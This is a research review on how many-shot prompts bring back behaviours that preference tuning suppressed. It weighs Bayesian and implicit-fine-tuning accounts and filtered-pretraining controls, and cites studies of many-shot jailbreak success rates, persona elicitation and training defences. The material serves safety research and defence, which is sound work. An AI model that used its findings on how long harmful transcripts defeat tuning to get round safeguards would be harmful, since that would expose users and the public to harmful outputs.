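The researchers fitted the formula to some steering strengths and tested it on others, using the same range of prompt lengths each time. The correlation of 0.98 therefore doesn't show whether the formula can predict behaviour after longer prompts. To test convergence, researchers would need to fit the formula to prompts of up to, say, 32 examples and then predict the results for 128.

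The choice of personas also favours convergence, because Bigelow and colleagues looked for behaviours that a model was unlikely to show at first but would show nearly 100% of the time within 128 examples. The formula has no term for a maximum below 100%, so as long as g and s are positive, the predicted probability always approaches 100%. A behaviour that levelled off at 60% would appear only as a poor fit.

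Results for harmful requests are less uniform. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found that attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded most often with 64 examples, at 63.5%, while attacks on two larger models had reached only 10.7% and 12.1% with 256. The larger models' crossovers could lie beyond 256 examples. The peak at 64 is harder to reconcile with log-odds that always rise. But these rates are averages over many requests, and a model could nearly always answer some of them and nearly always refuse others.

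Averaging is also an issue for the persona curves. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over 100 random sets of examples, and report that it fits these averages better than the raw data. If half of the prompts gave a probability of 1% and the other half 99%, the average would be 50%, although no single prompt gave a probability near 50%. Many abrupt changes at different prompt lengths could therefore produce a smooth average curve.

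The fit also cannot show whether the log-odds rise steadily from the first example, as the mixture view implies, or only after a bypass starts to fail. Probabilities of 0.1% and 0.0001% differ by 6.9 in log-odds, but that difference barely affects a correlation between probabilities. The researchers read the probabilities directly, so they had the figures to check this by comparing the formula with the measured log-odds of individual prompts at the low end of the curve.

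The formula must fail for any real model once prompts are long enough, because the term g·Nˢ grows without limit and the model's log-odds can't. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models all rescale the residual stream before the final step, which limits the log-odds between any two tokens. This limit may be high enough that a behaviour seems to return completely, but the formula can't be used to calculate it.

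### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

In their derivation, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a model uses Bayesian inference to update on its prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that real models do not, at least when the order of the data carries no information.

Such data are called exchangeable. In a record of coin flips, for example, every ordering of the same heads and tails is equally probable. Bruno de Finetti proved that treating an endless sequence as exchangeable is equivalent to treating it as independent draws from a source with some unknown property, such as the coin's bias. Predictions must then come from updating beliefs about that property by Bayes' rule.

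Falck and colleagues tested one consequence of this. Suppose a model, after reading 50 flips, gives the next one a 31% chance of heads. If the model writes many more flips itself, the average chance of heads should remain 31% at every later position, because its own output contains no new information about the coin. A component's weight is always a martingale (its expected future value equals its current value) when the model writes all the text, but for exchangeable data such as these flips, the predictions must be martingales too.

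One study tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models against an exact Bayesian model. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed the test when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100 more. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test that described, in words, patients with a symptom and a disease.

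A model doing Bayesian inference should also become more certain at a known rate as it sees more data. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 did so too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on the coin flips. They acknowledge that their small artificial datasets differ from ordinary uses of language.

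#### What the criticism affects

These results count against the idea that a model treats the examples in its prompt as interchangeable. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues treats them this way, because it depends on the number of examples and not on their order. It can still describe the average over many random orders, which is how they used it, but it may be wrong about a particular prompt. The results also count against taking simple mixtures of characters literally, such as one in which each character is rude with a fixed probability in every reply.

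The weight formula that Wolf and colleagues use requires only a probability for every whole text, which any token-by-token model supplies, so it holds even if Q and R are both sensitive to order. Suppose R repeats the tone of the previous reply 80% of the time. A prompt whose only rude reply comes last will then lead to different predictions from one whose only rude reply comes first. The model therefore fails the test for exchangeable data, but the formula still gives Q's correct weight after each prompt.

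*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) makes the same distinction. It describes a language model as a Bayesian mixture of processes that can depend on the text so far in any way. Exchangeability is a further assumption that simplifies each process to a fixed set of probabilities.

A drift in a model's predictions means that the model predicts later items will differ from earlier ones, so it is not in itself a contradiction. Such a prediction is wrong for coin flips but can be reasonable for a conversation, where people become angry or calm down.

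Conditioning is exact for every token-by-token model, so the defence is not evidence for the mixture view's assumptions that a particular model has a bad component with enough weight to matter, and that evidence for this component keeps arriving as the prompt grows.

#### How far real models are from Bayesian

A model might break the rules for exchangeable data only slightly. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured the size of these violations by comparing a model's predictions with those of an exact Bayesian model and counting the extra bits that the language model would need, on average, to encode the next symbol. After 256 two-symbol examples, the excess was 0.020 bits for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. For comparison, one flip of a fair coin takes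 a full bit to encode.

The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that the model only counts how often each symbol has occurred. The Qwen models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian model's than to those from counting, especially when there were few examples. After one example, counting gives every other symbol a probability of zero, whereas the Bayesian model and the language models still give unseen symbols some probability. Chlon and colleagues attribute the remaining order sensitivity to positional encoding, the part of a model that represents each token's position in the text.

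This reply is convincing for sequences of neutral symbols, but it may not extend to suppressed behaviour. Under Li and Teng's result, a model that is nearly perfect on average could still make large errors after a long transcript of harmful replies. Preference tuning aims specifically to change how a model responds to such material.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews a theorem by Xie and colleagues in which in-context learning amounts to Bayesian inference. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor trained on artificial text from a mixture of simple random processes, which must be distinguishable. It doesn't establish that a language model responds this way to an arbitrary prompt.

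### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

A rival account holds that a prompt acts like a temporary round of fine-tuning, so that reading examples has the same effect as training on them, although the stored weights never change. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove an exact version of one part of this idea.

Each layer of a language model contains an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, followed by the MLP. Let a be the output of the attention step for the current token when there is no prompt, and let δ be the change that the prompt makes to this output. The MLP multiplies what it receives by a weight matrix W, so with the prompt it computes W·(a + δ). The model would get the same result without the prompt if we added the following to W:

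ΔW = (W·δ)·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works because aᵀ·a equals ‖a‖², so ΔW·a = W·δ. For example, using single numbers instead of vectors and matrices, suppose W is 2, a is 1 and the prompt raises the attention output to 1.5. The MLP then computes 2 × 1.5 = 3. Raising W to 3 and leaving out the prompt gives the same answer. Dherin and colleagues show that theirs is the smallest change to W that works.

The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't show that the model is learning in the usual sense. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the effect of successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, the procedure used in ordinary training. They point out that this is largely a matter of algebra, since any series of additions to a weight matrix can be written that way. The required weight change also differs from one token to the next, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to all later inputs.

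Their experiments provide better evidence of learning. In a small model trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers, the implicit weight changes reduced prediction errors much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics but leaves models trained on language for future work.

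*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a real language model, LLaMA-7B. It found that the two responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and it concludes that their equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

Chen and colleagues apply the account to harmful examples. They found that a model's internal representation of a fixed harmful request moved steadily as the number of preceding examples rose from 1 to 16. Their derivation assumes that the examples act like a small step of fine-tuning to calculate the movement, so the result is consistent with the account but doesn't confirm it. A model doing Bayesian inference, with log-odds that rose with each example, could produce the same pattern.

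The two accounts can both be true, because a model could carry out an approximately Bayesian update by temporarily changing its effective weights. They also overlap on steering. In the full version of Dherin and colleagues' theorem, which covers the architecture of real models, the effect of a prompt includes a vector added to the activations, much like a steering vector. That would help explain why Bigelow and colleagues could offset the effect of examples with steering.

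Their experiments also suggest why the evidence might fade. In attention-based models, the implicit change from each additional example shrank towards zero as the prompt grew. The behaviour may still not level off, because the total effect keeps growing unless the changes shrink fast enough.

The accounts differ most in what a complete return of the behaviour would show. On the mixture view, a long prompt gives more weight to something the model already contains. But fine-tuning can also create new behaviour, as it did when He and colleagues used insecure code to train the original model, which had never had the planted fault. If a long prompt works similarly, a tuned model could come to match a badly behaved one even if tuning had removed the original behaviour.

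## Whether tuning changes the starting odds or what the model has learned

A prompt of bad examples can bring a behaviour back whether tuning changed the model a lot or very little. Tuning may only have lowered the behaviour's starting odds, as the simplest version of the mixture view implies. It may also have damaged the model's knowledge of the behaviour, so that even after hundreds of examples the model would show the behaviour less reliably than it did before tuning. The model's in-context curves before and after tuning should look different in these two cases, so comparing them distinguishes the cases better than checking only whether the behaviour returns.

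### A Bayesian law for the in-context curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula that separates the two effects. As in the mixture view, the model consists of a component Q that shows the behaviour and a remainder R. Every example in the prompt shows the behaviour, and the formula treats all examples as equally informative. Let p_Q be the probability that Q gives to such an example, and p_R the probability that R gives to it. After n examples, the log-odds of Q are

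log( w/(1 − w) ) + c·n·log( p_Q/p_R ).

If wₙ is the corresponding weight, the probability that the model shows the behaviour next is

wₙ·p_Q + (1 − wₙ)·p_R.

The researchers fit the efficiency, c, to each model's data because examples can contain many tokens and vary in how informative they are. With c = 0.1, ten examples provide as much evidence as one would with c = 1. The evidence per example, d = c·log(p_Q/p_R), is constant, whereas in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues each further example adds less.

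Suppose that p_Q is 0.9, p_R is 0.3 and c is 1, as for the forum and the help desk. If tuning lowers the starting odds from 1:1,000 to 1:1,000,000, Q overtakes R after about 13 examples instead of about 6, but the behaviour's rate still rises to 90%. If tuning instead leaves the odds at 1:1,000 but lowers p_Q from 0.9 to 0.35, each example multiplies the odds by only 1.17. Q then needs about 45 examples to overtake R, and the behaviour's rate levels off near 35%.

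| Examples in the prompt | Before tuning | Tuning lowers only the starting odds | Tuning lowers only p_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 42% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 89% | 33% | 30% |
| 15 | 90% | 86% | 30% |
| 50 | 90% | 90% | 33% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 35% |

The level at which the curve flattens is the most useful clue to what tuning changed. Either starting odds of 1 to 3 × 10²¹ or an efficiency of 0.14 would also delay the turn to 45 examples, but the behaviour would still eventually reach 90%. After 20 examples, all three tuned models would show the behaviour between 30.0% and 31.3% of the time. If the context window fills up before the curve flattens, someone fitting the curve could easily mistake lost knowledge for low starting odds, or the reverse.

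### Small models trained on five known sources

Arora and colleagues tested the law on small language models for which the correct starting weights were known. They pretrained the models on artificial text drawn equally from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and produce a symbol from each. The language models had up to 16 layers and 114 million parameters, and those with at least three layers learned from examples in their prompts. Each test prompt contained a series of short sequences from one of the five processes, and the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct last symbol of each sequence. The fitted starting weights were noisy but roughly equal, which matched the equal shares in the training text, and longer sequences gave a higher efficiency.

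Given only the first 5% of a curve, the law also predicted the rest better than three rival formulas did. Its average error, as a fraction of the mean probability, was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law. But given the first 10%, the power law was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.042 compared with 0.044.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from one favoured source, using between 1% and 100% of the amount the models would see in five passes through the pretraining data. Light SFT strongly changed the starting weights but had little effect on the models' knowledge of the other four sources. Heavier SFT also lowered p_Q for those four. The training never penalised them, so the damage was presumably a side effect of changing parameters that all five sources shared.

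Model size complicates this result. Larger models needed more SFT before their starting odds shifted, but p_Q changed after about the same amount of SFT in models of every size. A much larger model might therefore lose some knowledge before most of the change in its starting odds.

DPO did more damage, lowering p_Q even for the favoured source, although the preferred text came from that source and the rejected text from one of the other four. DPO can do this because it rewards a wider gap between preferred and rejected text, not a higher probability for the preferred text. If the probability of the preferred text falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of the rejected text falls from 0.8 to 0.04, the ratio between them rises from 1 to 10, even though the model has become worse at predicting both. Lowering the starting weights of the four disfavoured sources would also have widened the gap, so the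 objective didn't require any loss of knowledge.

Tuning also made the curves harder to fit. The Bayesian law's average error rose from 0.028 before tuning to 0.070 after SFT and 0.085 after DPO, and the rival laws fit almost equally badly. The fitted values are therefore least reliable after heavy tuning, when they also indicate the most damage.

#### A case where only the starting odds moved

In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict series of labels. A quarter of the series followed a more complex rule than the rest. The researchers then removed that quarter and continued training for 20,000 steps. The weight of the complex rule, inferred from the models' predictions, fell from 0.25 to about one in 25 million. The models still responded to evidence for the rule as an ideal Bayesian predictor with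 this lower weight would. They needed about seven more observations to start predicting by the rule than an ideal predictor with the original weight, a small delay given that the weight had fallen about six-million-fold. When the researchers restored the original data and objective, the old weight returned within 200 to 600 steps.

In another version, Li and colleagues kept the same data but changed the objective, rewarding the models for the probability they placed on the correct label. The weight of the complex rule stayed the same, but the models' log-odds became eight to ten times larger. So tuning can make a model more confident without changing its starting odds or what it has learned, and Arora's law has no separate term for this.

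The same task gave a less tidy result with 14 language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of tuning. After three observations that fitted only the complex rule, their predictions moved between 9% and 43% as far as an ideal reader's. Even if the ideal reader had given that rule a starting weight of only 0.5%, its predictions would have moved more than 80% as far. None of the 126 measured curves matched what a low starting weight would produce, so a weak response to examples does not always mean low starting odds. Tuning was not the cause either, because no stage of it changed the shape of the response.

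### Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning

Arora and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets. Two contained reasoning questions, three contained personality questions answered as a psychopath, a narcissist or a Machiavellian would, and one paired harmful requests from HarmBench with compliant answers. The fitted starting weights of the unsafe behaviours were lower in the tuned model, but after enough examples the weight of the unsafe component levelled off near its maximum in both versions. The researchers conclude that tuning changed the starting odds of these behaviours but not the model's knowledge of them.

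The researchers' own fitted values are less clear-cut. The table gives p_Q and c for the four unsafe datasets. The personality questions have two values of p_Q because the researchers fitted each trait together with its opposite.

| Dataset | p_Q, base | p_Q, tuned | c, base | c, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.61 and 0.62 | 0.99 and 1.00 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
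| Narcissism | 0.53 and 0.62 | 0.98 and 1.00 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.61 and 0.63 | 0.99 and 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.064 |

If tuning had changed only the starting odds, p_Q and c would be the same in both versions. But p_Q fell by more than half on harmful requests. Under the law, the harmful component could therefore reach a weight of 100% while the behaviour stayed below half its former level.

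The drop in p_Q doesn't have to mean lost knowledge either. Arora and colleagues measured the probability of a fixed three-word opening that signals compliance, and the tuned model may have complied with different wording. Qi and colleagues found that tuning changes the first few tokens of a response most, so measuring only the opening may exaggerate the overall change. A fixed penalty on every response could also produce the drop, since subtracting 2.1 from the log-odds turns a probability of 0.85 into 0.39.

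On the personality questions, p_Q rose from around 0.6 in the base model to nearly 1 in the tuned model, which suggests that the tuned model adopted the personas more completely. But the base model performed worse in long prompts, and the law can only fit a rising curve here, so the fitted values for the base model may be too low.

Although the efficiency fell by a factor of two to four on these questions, the tuned model may not learn more slowly, because the evidence per example also depends on the ratio of p_Q to p_R. Suppose that for psychopathy p_R was 0.4 before tuning and 0.05 after it. With a p_Q of 0.6, each example would supply 0.155 × log(0.6/0.4), or 0.06 nats, in the base model. In the tuned model it would supply 0.064 × log(1/0.05), or 0.19 nats. The tuned model would learn about three times as fast despite its lower efficiency, which would agree with Wolf and colleagues' conjecture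 that tuning makes a bad component rarer but easier to distinguish.

#### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues also fitted the Bayesian law to seven tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163. Three rival formulas, which contain no components or starting odds, had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. The researchers accept that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, because other formulas fit equally well.

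The fit was worst on harmful requests, where it matters most for safety. For the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the error was about 2% of the mean probability on the personality questions and 19% on harmful requests. For Gemma 2B, the error on harmful requests was 121%. The conclusion about real preference tuning is also based on only one pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning.

### What happens in other models

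That pair may not be typical. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (*Spectrum Tuning*, 2025) tested the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks where the examples in the prompt contain information the model can't already have, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, where the examples mainly show what kind of answer is expected, tuning lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons.

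The models differed more in loss, which is higher when a model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen had higher loss than their base versions in all 50 comparisons. Tuning raised Llama's loss in 11 comparisons, lowered it in 3 and made no difference in 11. A study of Gemma or Qwen might therefore have found a larger change in how tuned models learn from examples.

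Part of the decline looks like overconfidence. When the models had to predict one person's answers to the World Values Survey from up to 21 earlier answers, accuracy was 42.1% for the base Gemma model and 40.4% for the tuned one. But the average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct answer fell from 22% to 1.7%. Larger log-odds, like those the reward objective produced in Li and colleagues' small models, would have this effect. Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that tuning may create strong priors that are hard to override with examples. But they average their results over different numbers of examples, so we can't tell low starting odds from slow learning.

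Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tracked these effects as tuning became stronger in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They trained models to favour one side of everyday questions about values, such as whether individual choice should come before the group. During SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions. Their ability to answer from the other side on request, and to recognise which answer expressed that side, declined more slowly. The default changed before the response to the prompt did, much as light and heavy SFT differed in the five-source experiments. In RLHF and DPO, the models lost more of these abilities when the KL penalty was weaker.

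By the end of training, Llama-3.1 could hardly recognise the opposing answers or give them on request, but a few further updates on recognition questions alone restored both abilities. It then succeeded at each more than 90% of the time and mostly kept its trained default. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may account for some of the recovery. The prompts also contained instructions rather than examples, so the results are only indirect evidence about in-context curves.

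#### Knowledge the model has but does not use

A tuned model that responds weakly to evidence may still represent that evidence internally. Laubrock (2026) tested this in *Represented but misread* using signal detection theory, which separates a judge's leaning towards one answer from its sensitivity, the ability to tell two cases apart. Six base models and their tuned versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On average, tuning lowered sensitivity by 0.34 standard deviations, whereas a change in starting odds alone would have altered only the leaning.

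Simple classifiers could still separate the two kinds of text using the models' internal activations. Classifiers also did well on every model in a second test, which covered whether statements with negation were true. Tuning improved the answers of several models whose answers had not reflected this information. Laubrock concludes that tuning changed how the models turned their internal representations into answers. Tuning also changed how the models used stated odds. When the prompt gave different odds that a text came from an AI, base models shifted their log-odds by less than the stated change, and most tuned models shifted theirs by more.

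Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, measured more exactly the difference between the information a model holds and the information it uses. They tuned small models with a training signal that did not depend on one kind of information learned in pretraining. After SFT, the part of this information that helped predict the next token was still 98% as easy to decode from the activations, but the models' decisions were only 15% as sensitive to it as before. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty earned the same reward and left that sensitivity unchanged. The researchers found erasure only after 50,000 steps with heavy weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, and only of information that neither the reward nor next-token prediction required.

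A low or flat in-context curve therefore can't by itself show that a model has forgotten a behaviour. But the reward in these experiments didn't depend on the information, whereas preference tuning penalises the unwanted behaviour, so it could erase more.

### Intercept and slope

Power laws offer another way to describe what tuning changes. Let L be the negative log-probability of a bad response after n examples. In the simplest version,

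log L = A − α·log n,

which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Raising the intercept A makes the bad response less likely at every prompt length. Reducing α flattens the line, so additional examples help less. If α is 0.5 and tuning doubles L everywhere, an attacker needs four times as many examples to get back to the same L. If tuning reduces α to zero, no number of examples is enough.

The intercept differs from the starting odds in the Bayesian law because raising the intercept multiplies the number of examples needed to bring the behaviour back, while lowering the starting odds adds a fixed number. A long enough prompt still works after either change, but it may not if the line becomes flatter.

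Anil and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that use many examples and found that tuning raised the number of examples needed without changing the rate at which models learned from them. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reduced that rate by training a model on the attack itself.

#### Training against long transcripts

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were transcripts in which an assistant repeatedly insulted users or answered harmful questions, then ended with a polite reply or a refusal. Others, included to preserve the model's other abilities, were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model had to solve from examples. Half of the transcripts used made-up speaker markers instead of the model's own. The researchers believe this variety explains why their training changed the slope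 when earlier efforts had not.

For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to +0.001, which is nearly flat. On two sets of harmful requests not used in training, the slopes after training were +0.010 and +0.002, so further examples no longer made harmful answers more likely. For new requests from the training collection, the slope was still slightly negative, at −0.011.

The next table shows how often the model replied appropriately after a long transcript of bad examples, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave similar figures.

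| Test set | Examples in the prompt | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 48 | 4% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, same collection as in training | 48 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second collection | 48 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third collection | 28 | 79% | 96% |

The original model had replied appropriately on the insult set 98% of the time with no examples in the prompt and 58% of the time with four. The training therefore removed this steep decline, at least over the prompt lengths the researchers tested.

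Those lengths were short, because the researchers kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens. From the slope that remained on the first collection of harmful requests, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. A million-token window holds about 30 times as much text. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer transcripts might deal with this.

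#### The cost to ordinary use

A model that learned to disregard every example in its prompt would resist these attacks, but it could no longer learn new tasks from examples. To check for this, the researchers gave the trained model up to 64 examples of a simple labelling rule for strings of ones and zeros, without stating the rule. It did as well as the original model. It scored 7.73 out of 10 for ordinary conversation, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

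The fine-tuned model did somewhat worse in long, harmless conversations. On two sets of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the original model's replies 52% and 53% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's 23% and 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style, because the fine-tuned model gave plainer answers with fewer lists and less explanation. The result for in-context learning is encouraging, but it comes from one artificial task, and the training data included similar puzzles. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't test whether the model could still pick up a person's opinions or writing style from examples, which Sorensen and colleagues found tuned models do worse at.

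#### Why a flat line does not mean forgetting

In Bayesian terms, this training could have flattened the line without removing any knowledge of how to insult people. It teaches the model a new pattern, in which a polite reply follows a long run of insults. Each further insult fits this pattern as well as it fits the rude component, so the evidence each example adds for the rude component falls to zero, while p_Q can stay as high as it was.

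A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. Ackerman and Panickssery also trained a version of the model to predict some of the bad replies inside the transcripts, which should have preserved or improved its knowledge of them. This training was very effective at flattening the lines, but they did not pursue it because they thought the risk of teaching the model the behaviour they wanted to prevent was too great.

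## Whether a long prompt recalls a behaviour or teaches it

An in-context curve can stay flat when a model retains a behaviour and rise when the model never had it, so the curve alone doesn't show whether tuning removed the behaviour. Suppose that a tuned model starts to insult users after 40 insults in its prompt. Tuning may have left the model's old rudeness in place, and the examples brought it back. Or tuning may have erased the rudeness, and the model learned it again from the prompt, as it could learn to answer in rhyme. The replies and the curve would look the same in both cases.

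*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates these two uses of examples. In task recognition, the examples only show the model which familiar task it faces. In task learning, the model works out a new mapping from inputs to labels. One way to tell them apart is to give the examples wrong labels. A model can still sort film reviews into positive and negative, because seeing reviews with those two words attached is enough to identify the task. If the mapping is new, the model can learn it only from the examples, so their labels have to be correct.

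This test doesn't work for insults, because they have no separate label to replace with a wrong one. If we replace the insults in the prompt with polite replies, the prompt no longer shows the behaviour.

### A model that never had the behaviour

A better control is a second model that never had the behaviour. Suppose a company pretrains one on the same text without the insults, then gives both models the same preference tuning. The tuning has to match because it can change how a model responds to examples in general, as Sorensen and colleagues found. Suppose the original model then needs 40 examples in its prompt before it is as likely as not to insult the user, and the control needs 200. The control has to learn the behaviour from its prompt, so the original must have kept something from pretraining that lets it need fewer examples.

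One model may need fewer examples than another because it starts with higher odds of the behaviour or because each example raises its odds more. If every example adds 0.1 nats to the log-odds, a model that starts at −4 needs 40 examples to reach even odds, and one that starts at −20 needs 200. The same counts would result if both models started at −4 but each example added 0.1 nats in the first and 0.02 in the second. Measuring each model's log-odds with no examples in the prompt would show which explanation is right.

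If both models needed 200 examples, the tuned model's earlier training would have given it no advantage, and the prompt could have taught it the whole behaviour. Its weights might still retain something that only further training would reveal, like the Korean in Lee and colleagues' bilingual model. If the tuned model needed 500 examples, more than the model that had never seen an insult, tuning would have made it resistant to such prompts, but we still wouldn't know what it had stored.

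Neither Arora and colleagues nor Bigelow and colleagues compared their in-context curves with those of a model never exposed to the behaviour. That comparison would have required pretraining a model from scratch.

### Learning an arbitrary labelling

Bigelow and colleagues did test a behaviour that no tuning had suppressed. Their prompts contained sentences of financial news labelled "positive", "neutral" or "negative", but they rotated the labels so that each took on the meaning of another. A model that used the words in their ordinary sense would get every sentence wrong.

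The formula that fitted the suppressed personas also fitted this task. Its correlation with held-out data was 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the personas. It fitted traits the model readily showed from the start, such as an interest in science, less closely (0.87). Because the same kind of curve describes behaviours that tuning suppressed, behaviours that were common anyway and a labelling the model had to learn, we can't tell from its shape whether a behaviour was stored.

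The number of examples needed may be more informative. The model needed substantially more examples to adopt the rotated labels than the personas, as we would expect if it recalled the personas and learned the labels. But the two tasks differ in other ways. The labelling task has three possible answers instead of two, and the model may have had a stronger tendency against misusing the word "positive" than against answering as a psychopath would.

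In principle, the rotation takes very little evidence to learn. Three labels can be matched to three meanings in only six ways, so a reader who thought all six equally likely could find the right one from two labelled sentences with different meanings. The model must either have started with a strong expectation that the labels would keep their usual meanings, or have learned much more slowly than an ideal reader.

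A supporter of the mixture view could reply that pretraining text contains puzzles with swapped labels, so the model has a component for those too. That may be true, but it makes the view less informative. If a model has a component for everything it can learn from a prompt, then saying that a component for insults survives means only that the model can learn to insult.

### Models with filtered pretraining data

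Researchers have built models that were never exposed to certain material by filtering pretraining data, mostly to keep out knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much retraining on the missing subject as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

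Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text gave a clearer sign of whether knowledge was hidden or missing. It quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's processing of chosen material, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Training on ordinary text can disrupt whatever hides a fact, but it can't teach the model a fact that isn't in the text.

Two of the prompt tests make a similar distinction. In one, the prompt contained 16 questions with their answers, followed by a different question. Such a prompt can bring out knowledge that a model has, but it doesn't contain the answer to the new question. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one, especially when they couldn't compare the answer options side by side. In the other test, the prompt included the abstract of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered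 models did well. This shows that they could use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them, not that they had stored them. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and abstracts together.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computation.

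They also retrained models on medical papers until their predictions were as good as the unfiltered model's. A model that had learned medicine and then been through a standard unlearning method needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the token-filtered model, even though its predictions were much worse at the start. Its earlier learning still gave it an advantage, which was not visible in its initial scores. The 40 and 200 examples showed the same pattern with prompting instead of retraining.

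Slow relearning doesn't always mean that less is stored. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and, once every 50 steps, trained the model to make some of them less probable. At about a billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. Part of this twentyfold gap could come from the extra training suppressing medical knowledge that slipped through the filter. The rest would be resistance to learning, which the models of He and colleagues also showed.

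Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the gap in retraining speed between filtered and unfiltered models can vanish or reverse without any change in either model's outputs. Counting the examples needed in a prompt avoids this problem, because two models that give the same outputs for every prompt must also respond in the same way as examples are added.

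Both kinds of comparison require an unexposed control, which is hard to guarantee. Rathi and Radford point out that people could prompt GPT-2 to produce basic French, although its English training documents contained only scattered French phrases. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model that was meant to learn only from text published before 1931 but had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks make a head start look smaller than it is. If a few insults had slipped through the filter in the invented case, the second model might have needed 100 examples instead of 200.

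### Knowledge, skills and dispositions

How much a prompt can teach depends on what the model lacks. A prompt can often supply a missing fact in a sentence, as the tests with abstracts showed. A skill is harder to supply, because the model has to carry out steps on a problem that the examples don't contain.

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LittleLearner* with a 5-billion-parameter model. They pretrained it on 88 billion tokens of elementary-school material, filtered to exclude concepts, facts and vocabulary taught after the fifth grade of US schools, which pupils finish at about eleven. They trained a second model of the same design on unfiltered text. The first model solved fewer than half as many eighth-grade mathematics problems as the second, even when both had 1,024 attempts per problem.

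The researchers then put three worked solutions for each type of problem in the prompt. The filtered model copied the style of the solutions, for example by writing shorter answers, and did slightly better on elementary problems but no better on more advanced ones. Written explanations didn't help either. The lack of weight changes doesn't fully explain the prompt's limits, because reinforcement learning on more advanced problems helped no more than training on elementary ones.

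Three examples are far fewer than the hundreds in a long prompt. Li and colleagues also note that in-context learning may be weaker in models of this size than in frontier models. Bigelow and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned an unfamiliar language from a prompt, so prompts can teach some skills.

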